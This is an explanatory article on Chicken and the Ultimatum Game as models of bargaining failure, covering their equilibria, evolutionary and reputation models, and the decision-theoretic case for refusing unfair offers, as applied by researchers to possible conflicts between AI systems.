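# Chicken and the Ultimatum Game as Models of Bargaining Failure Between AI Systems

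## How the two games work and why they model disputes over outcomes

Chicken and the Ultimatum Game are simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Economists and political scientists have studied these games for decades, and biologists study Chicken under the name Hawk–Dove. Researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems now use both games because they show how two parties can want a deal and still fail to reach one.

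Such an ending is a *bargaining failure*, because it leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. War is the usual example. Two states that fight over a province and then sign a treaty could have signed the same treaty without fighting and lost no soldiers. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation that studies conflict between AI systems. In it, Clifton warned that such losses may grow enormously as the parties become more capable. Machines may also differ from people in how firmly they can commit to a course of action and how well they can predict one another.

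Theorists disagree about what capable agents would do in these games, even though they argue from the same few payoffs. Some think a rational agent accepts any offer that is better than nothing. Others expect it to reject unfair offers and to receive fair ones because proposers anticipate this. Pessimists reply that two very capable agents can each insist on terms the other will refuse.

### Chicken

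A *payoff* is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. It reflects everything the player cares about, including pride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a complete program of play, which specifies what a player will do in response to whatever the others might do. In Chicken, a strategy is a single choice to Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve, which each driver makes without knowing what the other has chosen.

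Clifton's version has the following payoffs. Each cell lists the payoff for the row driver (Row), then for the column driver (Column).

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, if one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares keeps the road and gets 1, while the one who swerves gets −1 for backing down. If both dare, they crash and each gets −10.

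An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Three of the four cells, (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are Pareto-optimal because moving from any of them to another cell makes at least one driver worse off. The crash is not Pareto-optimal, because every other cell is better for both drivers. Even a driver who gets −1 is nine points better off than in a crash.

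A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The natural compromise, in which both drivers swerve, isn't an equilibrium because if Column is going to swerve, Row can dare and get 1 instead of 0. The crash isn't one either, since either driver could swerve and get −1 instead of −10. The game has two *pure* equilibria, meaning ones in which neither driver leaves anything to chance. In each, one driver dares and the other swerves. When Row dares and Column swerves, Row already has the best payoff in the table, and Column could only change −1 to −10. The same holds with the roles reversed. Row prefers one equilibrium and Column prefers the other, and because the game is symmetric, the payoffs don't favour either driver.

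There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers use a *mixed strategy*, a plan to choose at random with fixed probabilities. Write K for the cost of a crash, so that K = 10 here, and suppose that Column dares with probability q. Row's average payoff is then:

- from swerving: 0 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = −q
- from daring: 1 × (1 − q) − K × q = 1 − q − Kq

Row has no reason to randomise unless daring and swerving have the same expected payoff. Setting the two payoffs equal and cancelling the −q on both sides leaves Kq = 1, so q = 1/K. The same reasoning applies to Column. If K is 10, each driver dares 10% of the time. Both dare and crash in 1% of games, one dares and the other swerves in 18%, and both swerve in 81%. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1. Both would do better if they agreed to obey a coin toss they could both see, with heads giving Row the road and tails giving it to Column.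 They would then never crash, and each would average 0.

This equilibrium can describe drivers who don't choose at random. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the randomness can represent each driver's uncertainty about the other's payoffs. If each driver's payoffs differ slightly from the published ones in ways the other can't observe, each may make a definite choice and still seem unpredictable to the other.

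As K rises, crashes become rarer faster than they become worse. At K = 100 each driver dares one time in a hundred, they collide once in ten thousand games, and the average loss is 0.01, down from 0.1 at K = 10. This result assumes that each driver knows exactly how likely the other is to dare, so it doesn't show that sufficiently terrible weapons are safe. A driver who has to guess should dare whenever the guess is below 1/K. At K = 10 that threshold is 10%, and for a driver who guesses 5%, daring is worth 0.45 on average and swerving −0.05. If both drivers make that guess, both will dare, and they will crash every time. Clifton lists two ways a crash can happen: bad luck in the mixed equilibrium, and players aiming at different equilibria.

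The pure equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs. If the crash cost 2 instead of 10, the same two cells would remain equilibria, but each driver would now dare half the time in the mixed equilibrium. The exact payoffs therefore matter when chance or uncertainty is involved, as it nearly always is in real disputes. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to Chicken, and by the early 1970s political scientists had applied the game to international crises widely enough for a review of the work to appear.

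### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a *proposer* has $10 to divide and offers part of it to a *responder*. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. There is only one offer and one answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the offer is a whole number of dollars and at least $1, and that each player cares only about their own dollars, so payoffs equal dollars. A responder who hated being short-changed would have different payoffs and would therefore be playing a different game. Harsanyi described games of this kind in 1961, and economists have run laboratory versions since 1982.

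On the surface, the Ultimatum Game differs from Chicken because its players have different roles and the responder knows the offer before answering. That knowledge is what makes the moves sequential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a firm may settle its marketing campaign months before a rival does, but if neither knows the other's plan when it decides, they are in effect moving at the same time. In the Ultimatum Game, the responder really does move second because they know the offer when they decide.

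A proposer's strategy is therefore just a number, while a responder's strategy has to cover every possible offer, including those never made. The simplest such plan is a minimum, such as accepting $3 or more and refusing anything less. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modelled responders in this way, with 40 units to divide, and found 40 pure Nash equilibria, one for every possible offer. The $10 game has ten, for the same reason. If the responder's minimum is $5, the proposer does best by offering exactly $5, because a higher offer would give away more than necessary and a lower one would be refused. The responder, who gets $5, gains nothing by changing the minimum. The same argument works for a minimum of $1 or $7.

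All ten of these equilibria are Pareto-optimal, because an accepted split hands out the full $10 and one player can gain only at the other's expense. The two players rank them in opposite order. Only refusal is wasteful, because it leaves each player with the *disagreement payoff*, the amount a player gets if no deal is made, which is zero here for both.

Most of the ten equilibria depend on a threat to refuse low offers. A responder with a $5 minimum would have to turn down an offer of $4, even though $4 is better than nothing. Game theorists rule out such threats with a stricter concept, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the time came. They find one by working backward from the end of the game. A responder offered $1 takes it because the alternative is nothing, and the same goes for every larger offer. A proposer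 who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. Gale and colleagues note that with an infinitely divisible dollar, the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium has the proposer offering nothing and the responder planning to accept any offer. With whole cents there are others, but the responder never gets more than one cent in any of them. One of the main points in dispute is whether a rational responder could nonetheless make a refusal credible.

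### Collective action problems and bargaining problems

The best-known game about cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the closely related Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or either can hunt smaller game alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner goes hungry. Clifton compares both games with Chicken, treating Swerve as cooperation and Dare as defection, using two quantities. *Greed* is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and *fear* is what a player gains by defecting against someone who defects.

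| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Greed | Fear | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, −1 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −10, −10 | 1 | −9 | One dares and the other swerves, either way round |

In the Stag Hunt, nobody is tempted to cheat a reliable partner, because cooperating yields 3 and cheating yields 2, but the players may not trust each other. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to do the same. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves temptation as well as mistrust. Even so, two players stuck at (−2, −2) would both prefer (−1, −1), and they can reach it if each can make a binding promise to cooperate on condition that the other does.

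Chicken has greed, because a driver who expects the other to swerve does best by daring. It also has the reverse of fear, because a driver who is sure the other will dare strongly prefers to swerve. If both dare and crash, each would have preferred a different outcome, but they disagree about which one. Row prefers the cell where only Column swerved, and Column prefers the cell where only Row did.

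In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni, also a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, used this difference to distinguish two kinds of problem. In a *collective action problem*, the parties agree on a better outcome, but individual incentives or mistrust keep them from it. In a *bargaining problem*, there are several Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the parties rank them differently. DiGiovanni counts the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt as collective action problems and calls Chicken and the Ultimatum Game prototypical bargaining problems. He separates the two kinds to ask how greater intelligence would affect each. Agents in a collective action problem lack a way to reach the outcome they want, so better technology for making and checking promises may be all they need. It is much less clear that a bargaining problem goes away as both sides become more capable, because the obstacle is the other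 agent, and each can use its new abilities to win the better deal.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar but narrower definition of a bargaining problem, as a game with several Pareto-optimal *equilibria* over which the players' preferences conflict. Both Chicken and the Ultimatum Game meet this definition. The paper contrasts bargaining problems with pure coordination, where several equilibria are equally good for everyone and the players need only settle on the same one. For example, two people who lose each other in a railway station may fail to meet even if neither cares where they meet. If one prefers to meet at the ticket office and the other at the clock, but both would rather meet at either place than not at all, they have a bargaining problem. The paper's own example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in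 which two people get 3 and 2 if they go to one concert together, 2 and 3 if they go to the other together, and nothing if they go separately.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses a more general formal model without moves or equilibria. In this model, a two-player bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements, each a pair of payoffs, and a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the players get if they reach no agreement. In the $10 game, the agreements are the ways of splitting the money, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). In Chicken, one can treat the crash as the disagreement point and the other three cells as the possible agreements.

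The Prisoner's Dilemma can also contain a bargaining problem, so problems of trust and problems of bargaining are less distinct than their names suggest. If the disagreement point is mutual defection, (−2, −2), mutual cooperation is the only single outcome that is better for both players. But the players could also agree to obey a shared lottery. With probability three-quarters both cooperate, and with probability one-quarter the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first player then averages −0.75 and the second −1.5. Both do better than −2, and no other arrangement would help one without hurting the other. A mirror-image lottery favours the second player, so players who have solved the problem of trust may still disagree over which lottery to use. Trust and bargaining are better understood as two obstacles that can both be present in a single dispute.

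Bargaining problems arise even in ordinary tasks such as scheduling a meeting. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two people's AI assistants must agree on a time. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and neither person gets anything. This happens if each assistant holds out for its own principal's favourite, although both people would have preferred any of the three slots to no meeting. The paper defines this kind of failure as one in which each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium, but the two strategies together do not form one.

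Disputes over territory work the same way. Researchers built Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, to test how well language models cooperate. The players can live in peace if each occupies a neutral province, disbands its armies and orders no further moves except to punish an aggressor. But two players may border the same neutral province, and only one of them can have it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) proves for a small board that giving the province to either player is a Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. Both players benefit from disarming, but they still have to decide who gets the province.

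In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues use an older example, a house sale from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining. A board of directors has authorized the buyer's agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months. If the seller learns this, the buyer has practically won. But if the seller has already made an equally firm commitment to $19,000, there will be no sale, even if both sides would have preferred a sale at either price to no sale. The two sides have made *incompatible demands*, meaning that the demands cannot both be met and each side has bound itself to accept nothing less.

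### The two games in one matrix

The Ultimatum Game resembles Chicken, although Chicken is a contest of nerve between equals and the Ultimatum Game involves one player offering money to the other. The resemblance is easier to see in a smaller version of the Ultimatum Game, in which the proposer can offer only $5 or $2. The responder will certainly accept $5, so the responder's policy is either to accept both offers or to refuse $2.

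| | Responder accepts either offer | Responder refuses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Proposer offers 2** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Gale and colleagues studied a game with the same structure, which they called the Ultimatum Minigame. Its payoffs are (2, 2), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 0).

The bottom left cell is a Nash equilibrium, and the one the proposer prefers. The proposer gets 8, the highest possible payoff, and the responder would get 0 instead of 2 by refusing. The top right cell is also an equilibrium, and the responder prefers it to the first. Against a responder who refuses 2, the proposer gets 5 by offering 5 and nothing by offering 2, while the responder already has 5 and can't do better. The top left cell has the same payoffs as the top right but isn't an equilibrium, because a proposer facing a responder who accepts anything would switch to offering 2.

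The proposer thus dares by offering 2, and the responder dares by refusing 2. If only one side dares, they reach a deal on that side's terms. If both dare, the proposer offers 2 expecting the responder to accept, the responder refuses, and both get nothing, as the bottom right cell shows. Each side has played its part in an equilibrium it likes, but their choices together produce the one outcome neither wanted.

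The two games differ in whether the tougher strategy is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. In the Ultimatum Game, the responder's policy of refusing 2 is weakly dominated by accepting it. If the proposer offers 5, both policies yield 5, and if the proposer offers 2, accepting yields 2 while refusing yields 0. Neither move in Chicken is weakly dominated. Daring is better than swerving against a driver who swerves (1 rather than 0) and worse against a driver who dares (−10 rather than −1), so a driver who expects the other to swerve has a reason to dare. A responder who takes the offer as fixed gains nothing by refusing it. A policy of refusing 2 can benefit the responder only if the proposer expects it and offers more, so the proposer has to learn of the policy, or guess it, before making the offer.

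The matrix also leaves out the order of play. It treats the responder's policy as fixed before the offer is seen, but in the actual game the responder sees the $2 offer first and can reconsider. Readers who expect responders to reconsider will see the top right equilibrium as having little practical importance, while those who think a responder can commit to a policy will see a game very close to Chicken.

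The games also differ in how failure comes about. In Chicken's mixed equilibrium, both drivers judge each other correctly and still crash 1% of the time. The 5-or-2 game has no equilibrium like that. If there is any chance of a $2 offer, the responder does best to accept it, so refusals never happen in equilibrium. A lost deal in this game therefore always means that at least one side misjudged the other or didn't respond in its own best interest to what the other was doing. This makes it harder to argue from the Ultimatum Game than from Chicken that rational agents will end in conflict.

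A responder can deter a low offer without being certain to refuse it. If the responder refuses $2 with probability r, a proposer who offers $2 gets $8 × (1 − r) on average. This equals the $5 from an equal split when r is three-eighths, so at any higher chance of refusal the proposer does better on average by offering the equal split.

In a laboratory Ultimatum Game, a refused offer costs the players a few dollars. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the game to two parties dividing a territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other rejects it, they go to war. Torges asks readers to picture the parties as AI systems bargaining over the resources of space, with weapons that would make the war extremely destructive. War can break out even if neither party wants it, because they have different ideas of an acceptable share and the responder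 is committed to rejecting offers below its own standard so that others cannot exploit it.

War changes the payoffs in the bottom right cell. Suppose each side then gets −10, as in a Chicken crash. Offering 2 is now worth 8 × (1 − r) − 10 × r on average, so a one-in-six chance of refusal makes it no better than offering 5. A proposer facing war can therefore be deterred by a much smaller risk of refusal than one who stands to lose only money. But a proposer who puts the risk at one in ten will still offer 2, because that is worth 6.2 on average. If the responder does refuse, both sides get −10, although even the deal that was worse for the responder would have given it 2 and the proposer 8.

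## The view that a rational agent accepts any positive offer

The reasoning that leads to a $1 offer, working backward from the responder's choice, is called *backward induction*. Once the proposer has made the offer, refusing can't raise it, and the game has no second round in which a refusal might benefit the responder. An earlier vow to turn down anything under $5 makes no difference, since keeping it would cost the responder $1 and gain nothing. Game theorists call such a threat *empty*, or not credible, and a proposer who recognizes this ignores it.

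The argument for this view needs few assumptions. Gale and colleagues reject the view as a prediction of how people behave, but grant that at first glance the case for it "seems ironclad". One difficulty in longer games is that a player may have to keep treating an opponent as perfectly rational after watching that opponent do something irrational. That can't happen in the Ultimatum Game, where each player moves only once. The proposer also doesn't need a theory of how the responder thinks, and only has to expect that the responder will not follow a weakly dominated policy, such as refusing $1.

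On this view, two agents who know each other to be rational always reach a deal in the Ultimatum Game, so no money is lost, although the split is lopsided. In Chicken, the drivers choose without seeing each other's move, so there is no last mover to reason back from, and both pure equilibria remain possible. If one driver visibly chose first, backward induction would predict a single outcome there too. The second driver would swerve to get −1 rather than −10, so the first would dare.

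### The equilibria that backward induction removes

The more generous Nash equilibria of the Ultimatum Game depend on a responder who would refuse a lower offer, but the refusal doesn't have to be certain. In the 5-or-2 matrix, 5 is a best offer if the chance of refusing 2 is at least 3/8. If the proposer always offers 5, the responder gets 5 whatever the chance of refusing 2, and so has no reason to change it. Every chance of refusal from 3/8 to 1 therefore gives a Nash equilibrium with an equal split.

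These equilibria exist because the proposer never offers 2, so planning to refuse it costs the responder nothing. Subgame perfection removes them by requiring the responder's plan to be optimal after every offer, including 2. The economist Reinhard Selten justified this requirement in 1975 by supposing that players sometimes make a move by mistake, as if their hands trembled. Say the proposer means to offer 5 but offers 2 by mistake with probability ε. A responder who accepts both offers averages 5(1 − ε) + 2ε, while one who refuses 2 averages 5(1 − ε). Accepting is better by 2ε, which is positive however rare the mistakes are. If the proposer makes this mistake once in a hundred games, refusing costs the responder an average of two cents a game.

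The argument also assumes that the proposer knows the responder's payoffs and is confident that the responder will neither make a mistake nor find a way to bind itself to its threat to refuse. The greedier the offer, the more confident the proposer has to be. A proposer who is sure that the responder would take $5 can offer $4 instead and keep $6 rather than $5, but this gains on average only if the chance of refusal is below one in six. A proposer who is sure that the responder would take $2 should cut the offer to $1 only if the chance of refusal is below one in nine. The case for an unequal offer is therefore stronger than the case for the smallest possible offer, which requires the proposer to be nearly certain about the other player.

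### Noisy learning

Gale and colleagues built their model on the possibility that a penalty of two cents is too small for anyone to learn from. Their agents learn by trial and error or by copying others who earn more, without reasoning about the game. The three economists think people usually arrive at their behaviour in the same way.

The model has one large population of proposers and another of responders, with 40 units to divide. Under the *replicator dynamics*, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average in its population, and it spreads faster the bigger the difference. A few agents in each population misread the game and pick up a strategy at random, as if they had learned it for some other game. This noise keeps every strategy in use, including low offers, so responders who refuse them earn less than those who accept.

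Refusal survives in these models because a refused offer costs the proposer more than the responder. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) give an example with ten euros in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a critical review of such models. A responder who refuses one euro loses one euro, while a proposer who offers one euro to someone who would have accepted only two or more loses eight. Proposers therefore learn quickly to avoid refusals, and low offers become rare. Refusing them then costs responders almost nothing, so noise can supply new refusers as fast as learning removes the old ones, and low offers earn proposers less than higher ones as long as enough refusers remain.

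When Gale and colleagues started both populations with an even spread of strategies and made them equally noisy, proposers eventually offered 7 of the 40 units. With responders ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer was 9, a little over 20% of the total. With responders a hundred times less noisy, it fell to 1, the classical answer. Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be the noisier side, because people are less attentive when less is at stake, and a responder choosing between one unit and nothing has very little at stake. When they built this into the model, the offer was 9 for all sixteen combinations of settings they tried. They caution against giving that number much weight, because it depends on which strategies the confused agents pick up. The outcome also depends on the starting point, since a population in which every proposer offers 1 and every responder accepts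 it stays there.

They also worked through a two-offer game by hand. In that game, refusal lasts only if responders are about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. The same calculation with the payoffs of the 5-or-2 matrix gives about 7.9. Noise alone would push responders toward refusing half the time, which is above the 3/8 refusal rate that makes a low offer unprofitable.

The model gives the classical result when noise produces too few refusers to deter the first mover. In a game called Best Shot, one player's contribution to a shared good is enough for both, and each would rather the other paid. In the simplified version, the first mover gets 0.4 by paying and 3.7 if the second mover pays instead. The second mover can threaten not to pay, but the threat works only if the chance of carrying it out is at least 89%. Noise doesn't produce that many refusers, so the model leads to the subgame-perfect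 outcome, in which the second mover pays. Results from experiments with people have been close to this outcome.

### Reputation

Responders in the noisy model never gain by refusing, but they lose so little that the habit persists. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) studies a case in which responders can gain by refusing, because later proposers may hear about it.

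The analysis begins with a version of the game that has only two possible offers, for example $4 and $1 out of $10, and players who take both roles. Three types of player matter. The first offers $1 and accepts anything, the second offers $4 and accepts anything, and the third, the fair type, offers $4 and refuses $1. When players have no information about past play, the first type always takes over eventually. Among players who all offer $4, nobody has a reason to refuse, so the second and third types earn the same and their numbers drift. At some point the fair type becomes rare enough for the first type to spread.

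Now suppose that players who offer $4 sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, and that this lowers their average offer to such a responder. The fair type then earns more than the generous type that accepts anything, so it no longer disappears through random drift. Either the stingy type or the fair type can take over, depending on the starting numbers. If the average offer falls by $1 and only those two types are present, the fair type takes over unless the stingy type starts with more than 70% of the population.

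Simulations with a continuous range of offers gave a similar result. Each of 100 players had a usual offer and a minimum they would accept, and played about 50 games in each role per generation. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, with small random changes in strategy. A proposer made their usual offer or, if it was lower, the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally they tried a slightly smaller one. When nobody learned about past deals, offers and minimums both fell close to zero. As more players heard about each deal, both rose toward one-half. Players who refused a low offer lost money in that game but earned it back through better offers from others, even if they never met the same proposer again.

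### Random variation in small populations

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), by Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, leaves out reputation and treats proposers and responders as equally noisy. Its simulations also have 100 players, and each plays all the others in both roles. One player at a time dies and another reproduces, with better earners more likely to reproduce. The *strength of selection* is how much more likely they are to do so. When it is weak, luck often decides which strategies spread. Occasionally a new player gets a random strategy.

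If new strategies rarely appear, at most two are usually present at once, and the success of each depends on how it does against the other. Suppose two types of player are splitting $10. The fairer type offers $4 and refuses anything less, while the stingier type offers $3 and accepts $3 or more. When the fairer type proposes, it keeps $6 and the stingier type accepts $4. When the stingier type proposes, the fairer type refuses the $3 and both get nothing. Over the two games the fairer type earns $6 and the stingier type $4, because the refusal cost the fairer type $3 and the stingier type $7.

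A lone fair player in a stingy population still does badly, because two stingy players who meet share the full $10 in both games. But the fair type does better than the stingy type once it makes up about 40% of the population, and under weak selection it can reach that share by chance. Rand and colleagues calculated that, with weak selection and rare newcomers, the most common strategy offers one-third and demands one-third. When newcomers are frequent, players face many strategies at once and do better by offering more than they demand. In a population of 100 where 2% of replacements are random newcomers, the most common strategy offers three-eighths and demands one-quarter. Under strong selection, offers and demands fall toward zero.

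It is unclear how much of this comes from selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a newcomer with a random strategy offers and demands one-half on average, far above the low values that selection favours, so random newcomers keep pushing the averages up. Without selection, the averages would settle at one-half, so a modeller can get any average between zero and one-half by weakening selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen reran the model with newcomers who differed only slightly from their parents, offers and demands dropped. They found the same bias in the model of Gale and colleagues. Even after correction, both models also imply that the most common minimum should be zero and higher minimums steadily rarer, which doesn't match what people report in experiments.

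Later models give similar results. In Ichinose and Sayama (2014), *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, players' decisions varied at random around their usual offers and minimums. This raised offers, because proposers left a safety margin, but responders' minimums rose only when a refusal had about an 80% or greater chance of bringing another offer. Schank and Miller (2026), whose paper is also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, question why selection should be weak on something as important to survival as dividing resources. In their own model, generous offers evolved only when agents lived in small groups and had to wait a minimum time between births, however much they earned. Of the three original models, the one based on reputation has the strongest explanation of refusal, because the refuser gains something by refusing.

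### How defenders of the classical view reply

Defenders of this view can accept all three models and still hold that a rational responder takes the dollar. The agents in these models copy, reproduce or stumble on strategies, and Gale and colleagues say that theirs do not optimise. Their equilibria also depend on learners who barely react to small losses. If every responder switched immediately to any strategy that paid even slightly more, none would keep refusing. Gale and colleagues expect the subgame-perfect outcome to prevail in what they call the "ultralong run", though they think this is too distant to matter for experiments. A highly capable agent might notice a loss of two cents immediately, so evidence about slow learners is a poor guide to how it would play.

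Some results with simple learners also support the classical answer. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, had two programs repeatedly divide 63 units, each learning which of its moves had earned the most. Without memory of the previous round, the proposer always settled on an offer below 10, and the responder accepted. With memory, offers rose to 55 or 56 out of 100, but the researchers had built in some of the responder's toughness by programming it to take each offer it accepted as its new minimum.

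The strategies available to responders can also make refusal more likely in a model. Most models let a responder choose only a minimum acceptable offer, as in the $10 game here. *“Anything Goes” in an Ultimatum Game?* (Vanderschraaf, 2025) lets responders accept or refuse each of five possible offers separately, which gives 32 plans. Proposers ended up making the lowest offer in 6,298 of 10,000 runs without noise. When responders could choose only a minimum, most runs ended with higher offers. A likely reason is that half of the 32 plans accept the lowest offer, but only one of the five minimums does, so greedy proposers start out with far more responders who will accept it when all 32 plans are available. Even then, responders generally didn't come to accept every offer. Many kept plans to refuse offers that proposers no longer made.

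Defenders of this view have two explanations for why people turn down money in laboratories. One is that these people care about something besides money, so the game they are playing has different payoffs. The other is that they bring habits from ordinary life into an artificial setting. Outside the laboratory, turning down a poor offer may build a reputation for toughness, or just mean that the buyer will try another shop. If the second explanation is right, the habit should fade with higher stakes, anonymity or practice. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, lists many experiments that varied these conditions.

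Refusals meant to build a reputation are the easiest for defenders of this view to explain. Backward induction supports refusing $1 today if doing so gets the responder $4 from someone else tomorrow. In a last game, with no future proposer to impress, the same responder should take the dollar. Nowak and colleagues excluded an extreme case from their simulations by requiring that players never demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. Without that rule, and with proposers who know each responder's minimum exactly, evolution leads proposers to give away almost everything. The responder's minimum then functions as the offer, and the proposer accepts any positive amount it leaves.

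## The view that refusing unfair offers brings fair ones

A responder in its last game has no reputation left to protect, so by backward induction it should accept a $1 offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is bad advice for a responder whose decisions the proposer can predict. Such a proposer offers the least that the responder will accept, which is $1 if the responder accepts anything and $5 if it refuses everything under $5. This holds even if the two have never met before and will never meet again.

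Human proposers can only guess the lowest offer a stranger will accept. Programs may do better, because one program can sometimes read another's code or run a copy of it to see what it does. People who think refusing unfair offers brings fair ones mostly have such programs in mind.

### Choosing a policy

The advice to take $1 follows from *causal decision theory*, under which an agent should choose the act with the best effects. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts this with a family of theories called *logical decision theory*. An agent following one of these theories treats its decision as the output of a procedure that others may already have worked through. If the procedure accepts a $1 offer, a proposer who has worked through it knows that and offers $1. The agent therefore compares policies that cover every offer it might get, taking into account how proposers would react to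 each policy.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's case of the hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver who is good at reading people finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will take the traveller to town only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who wouldn't pay never gets there. One contributor to the discussion of Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) concludes that an agent doesn't have to bind itself in advance to do well here, because it can simply pay when it arrives.

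The same reasoning implies that the responder should refuse $1 even after seeing the offer. Refusing costs it a dollar, but a responder that plans to refuse and then changes its mind on seeing the money has a policy of accepting, and a good predictor will have foreseen the change. Logical decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it keeps judging its policy as it would have before the offer arrived.

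The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the proposer correctly predicts with probability *a* whether a responder accepts anything or refuses everything under $5, and offers $1 if it expects the first policy and $5 if it expects the second. A responder who accepts anything averages 1 × a + 5 × (1 − a). One who refuses low offers averages 5 × a, because it gets nothing when the proposer misjudges it. Refusing pays better if *a* is above 5/9, or about 56%. At 90% accuracy, the refuser averages $4.50 and the other responder $1.40. If the offer doesn't depend on the responder's policy, refusing only loses money.

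This kind of decision theory has had little success among academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that defended one version. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong and had recommended major revisions, and the journal's editors rejected the paper. But an agent can follow the same policy without accepting the theory. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a causal decision theorist who sees the advantage of a policy ahead of time can commit to it.

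The argument from policies also justifies demanding much more than an equal split. Yudkowsky imagines a causal proposer who tests every possible offer on a simulation of an updateless responder. The simulated responder refuses anything under $9, so the proposer offers $9. If both players are updateless, the proposer must also consider its own policy, and it would be foolish to reward a responder for becoming the kind of agent that refuses anything less than $9. Yudkowsky says the situation then seems to become "precommitment warfare", in which neither side has an obvious advantage, and that nobody has derived a formal solution. He informally suggests that each side should have some idea of a fair division and make sure that nobody gains by asking it for more.

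### The fair policy

If $5 is fair, the simplest such policy is to accept $5 or more and refuse everything else. This deters low offers, but a proposer who sincerely believes that $4.99 is fair will offer that, and both players will get nothing because of a one-cent disagreement. Yudkowsky instead proposes accepting unfair offers some of the time. DiGiovanni calls this approach the Fair Policy, which accepts fair offers and refuses unfair ones just often enough that a proposer gains nothing by making them.

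How often the responder should accept an unfair offer depends on the proposer's payoffs. Let x be the offer and q the probability that the responder accepts it. The proposer keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so the offer earns the proposer q(10 − x) on average. A fair offer earns the proposer 5. The responder therefore needs q(10 − x) to be less than 5, so it accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

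| Offer | Acceptance probability (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accepted) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 62% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The averages for unfair offers are upper limits. If the responder accepted $4 exactly five times in six, the proposer would average $5 and have no reason to prefer a fair offer. Yudkowsky's responder accepts $4 83% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The proposer's average should fall a little further with each lower offer. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which adapts a passage from one of Yudkowsky's novels to the $10 game, stresses that the responder is not retaliating. A low offer may be an honest mistake,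 and the responder only has to make sure that the proposer doesn't gain from it.

The margin needed depends on who else is playing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a responder who accepts a $3 offer 70% of the time, which leaves the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one in 14 responders are pushovers who accept that offer 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell the two kinds apart does better by offering $3 to everyone. Responders may then have to refuse more often than the table implies.

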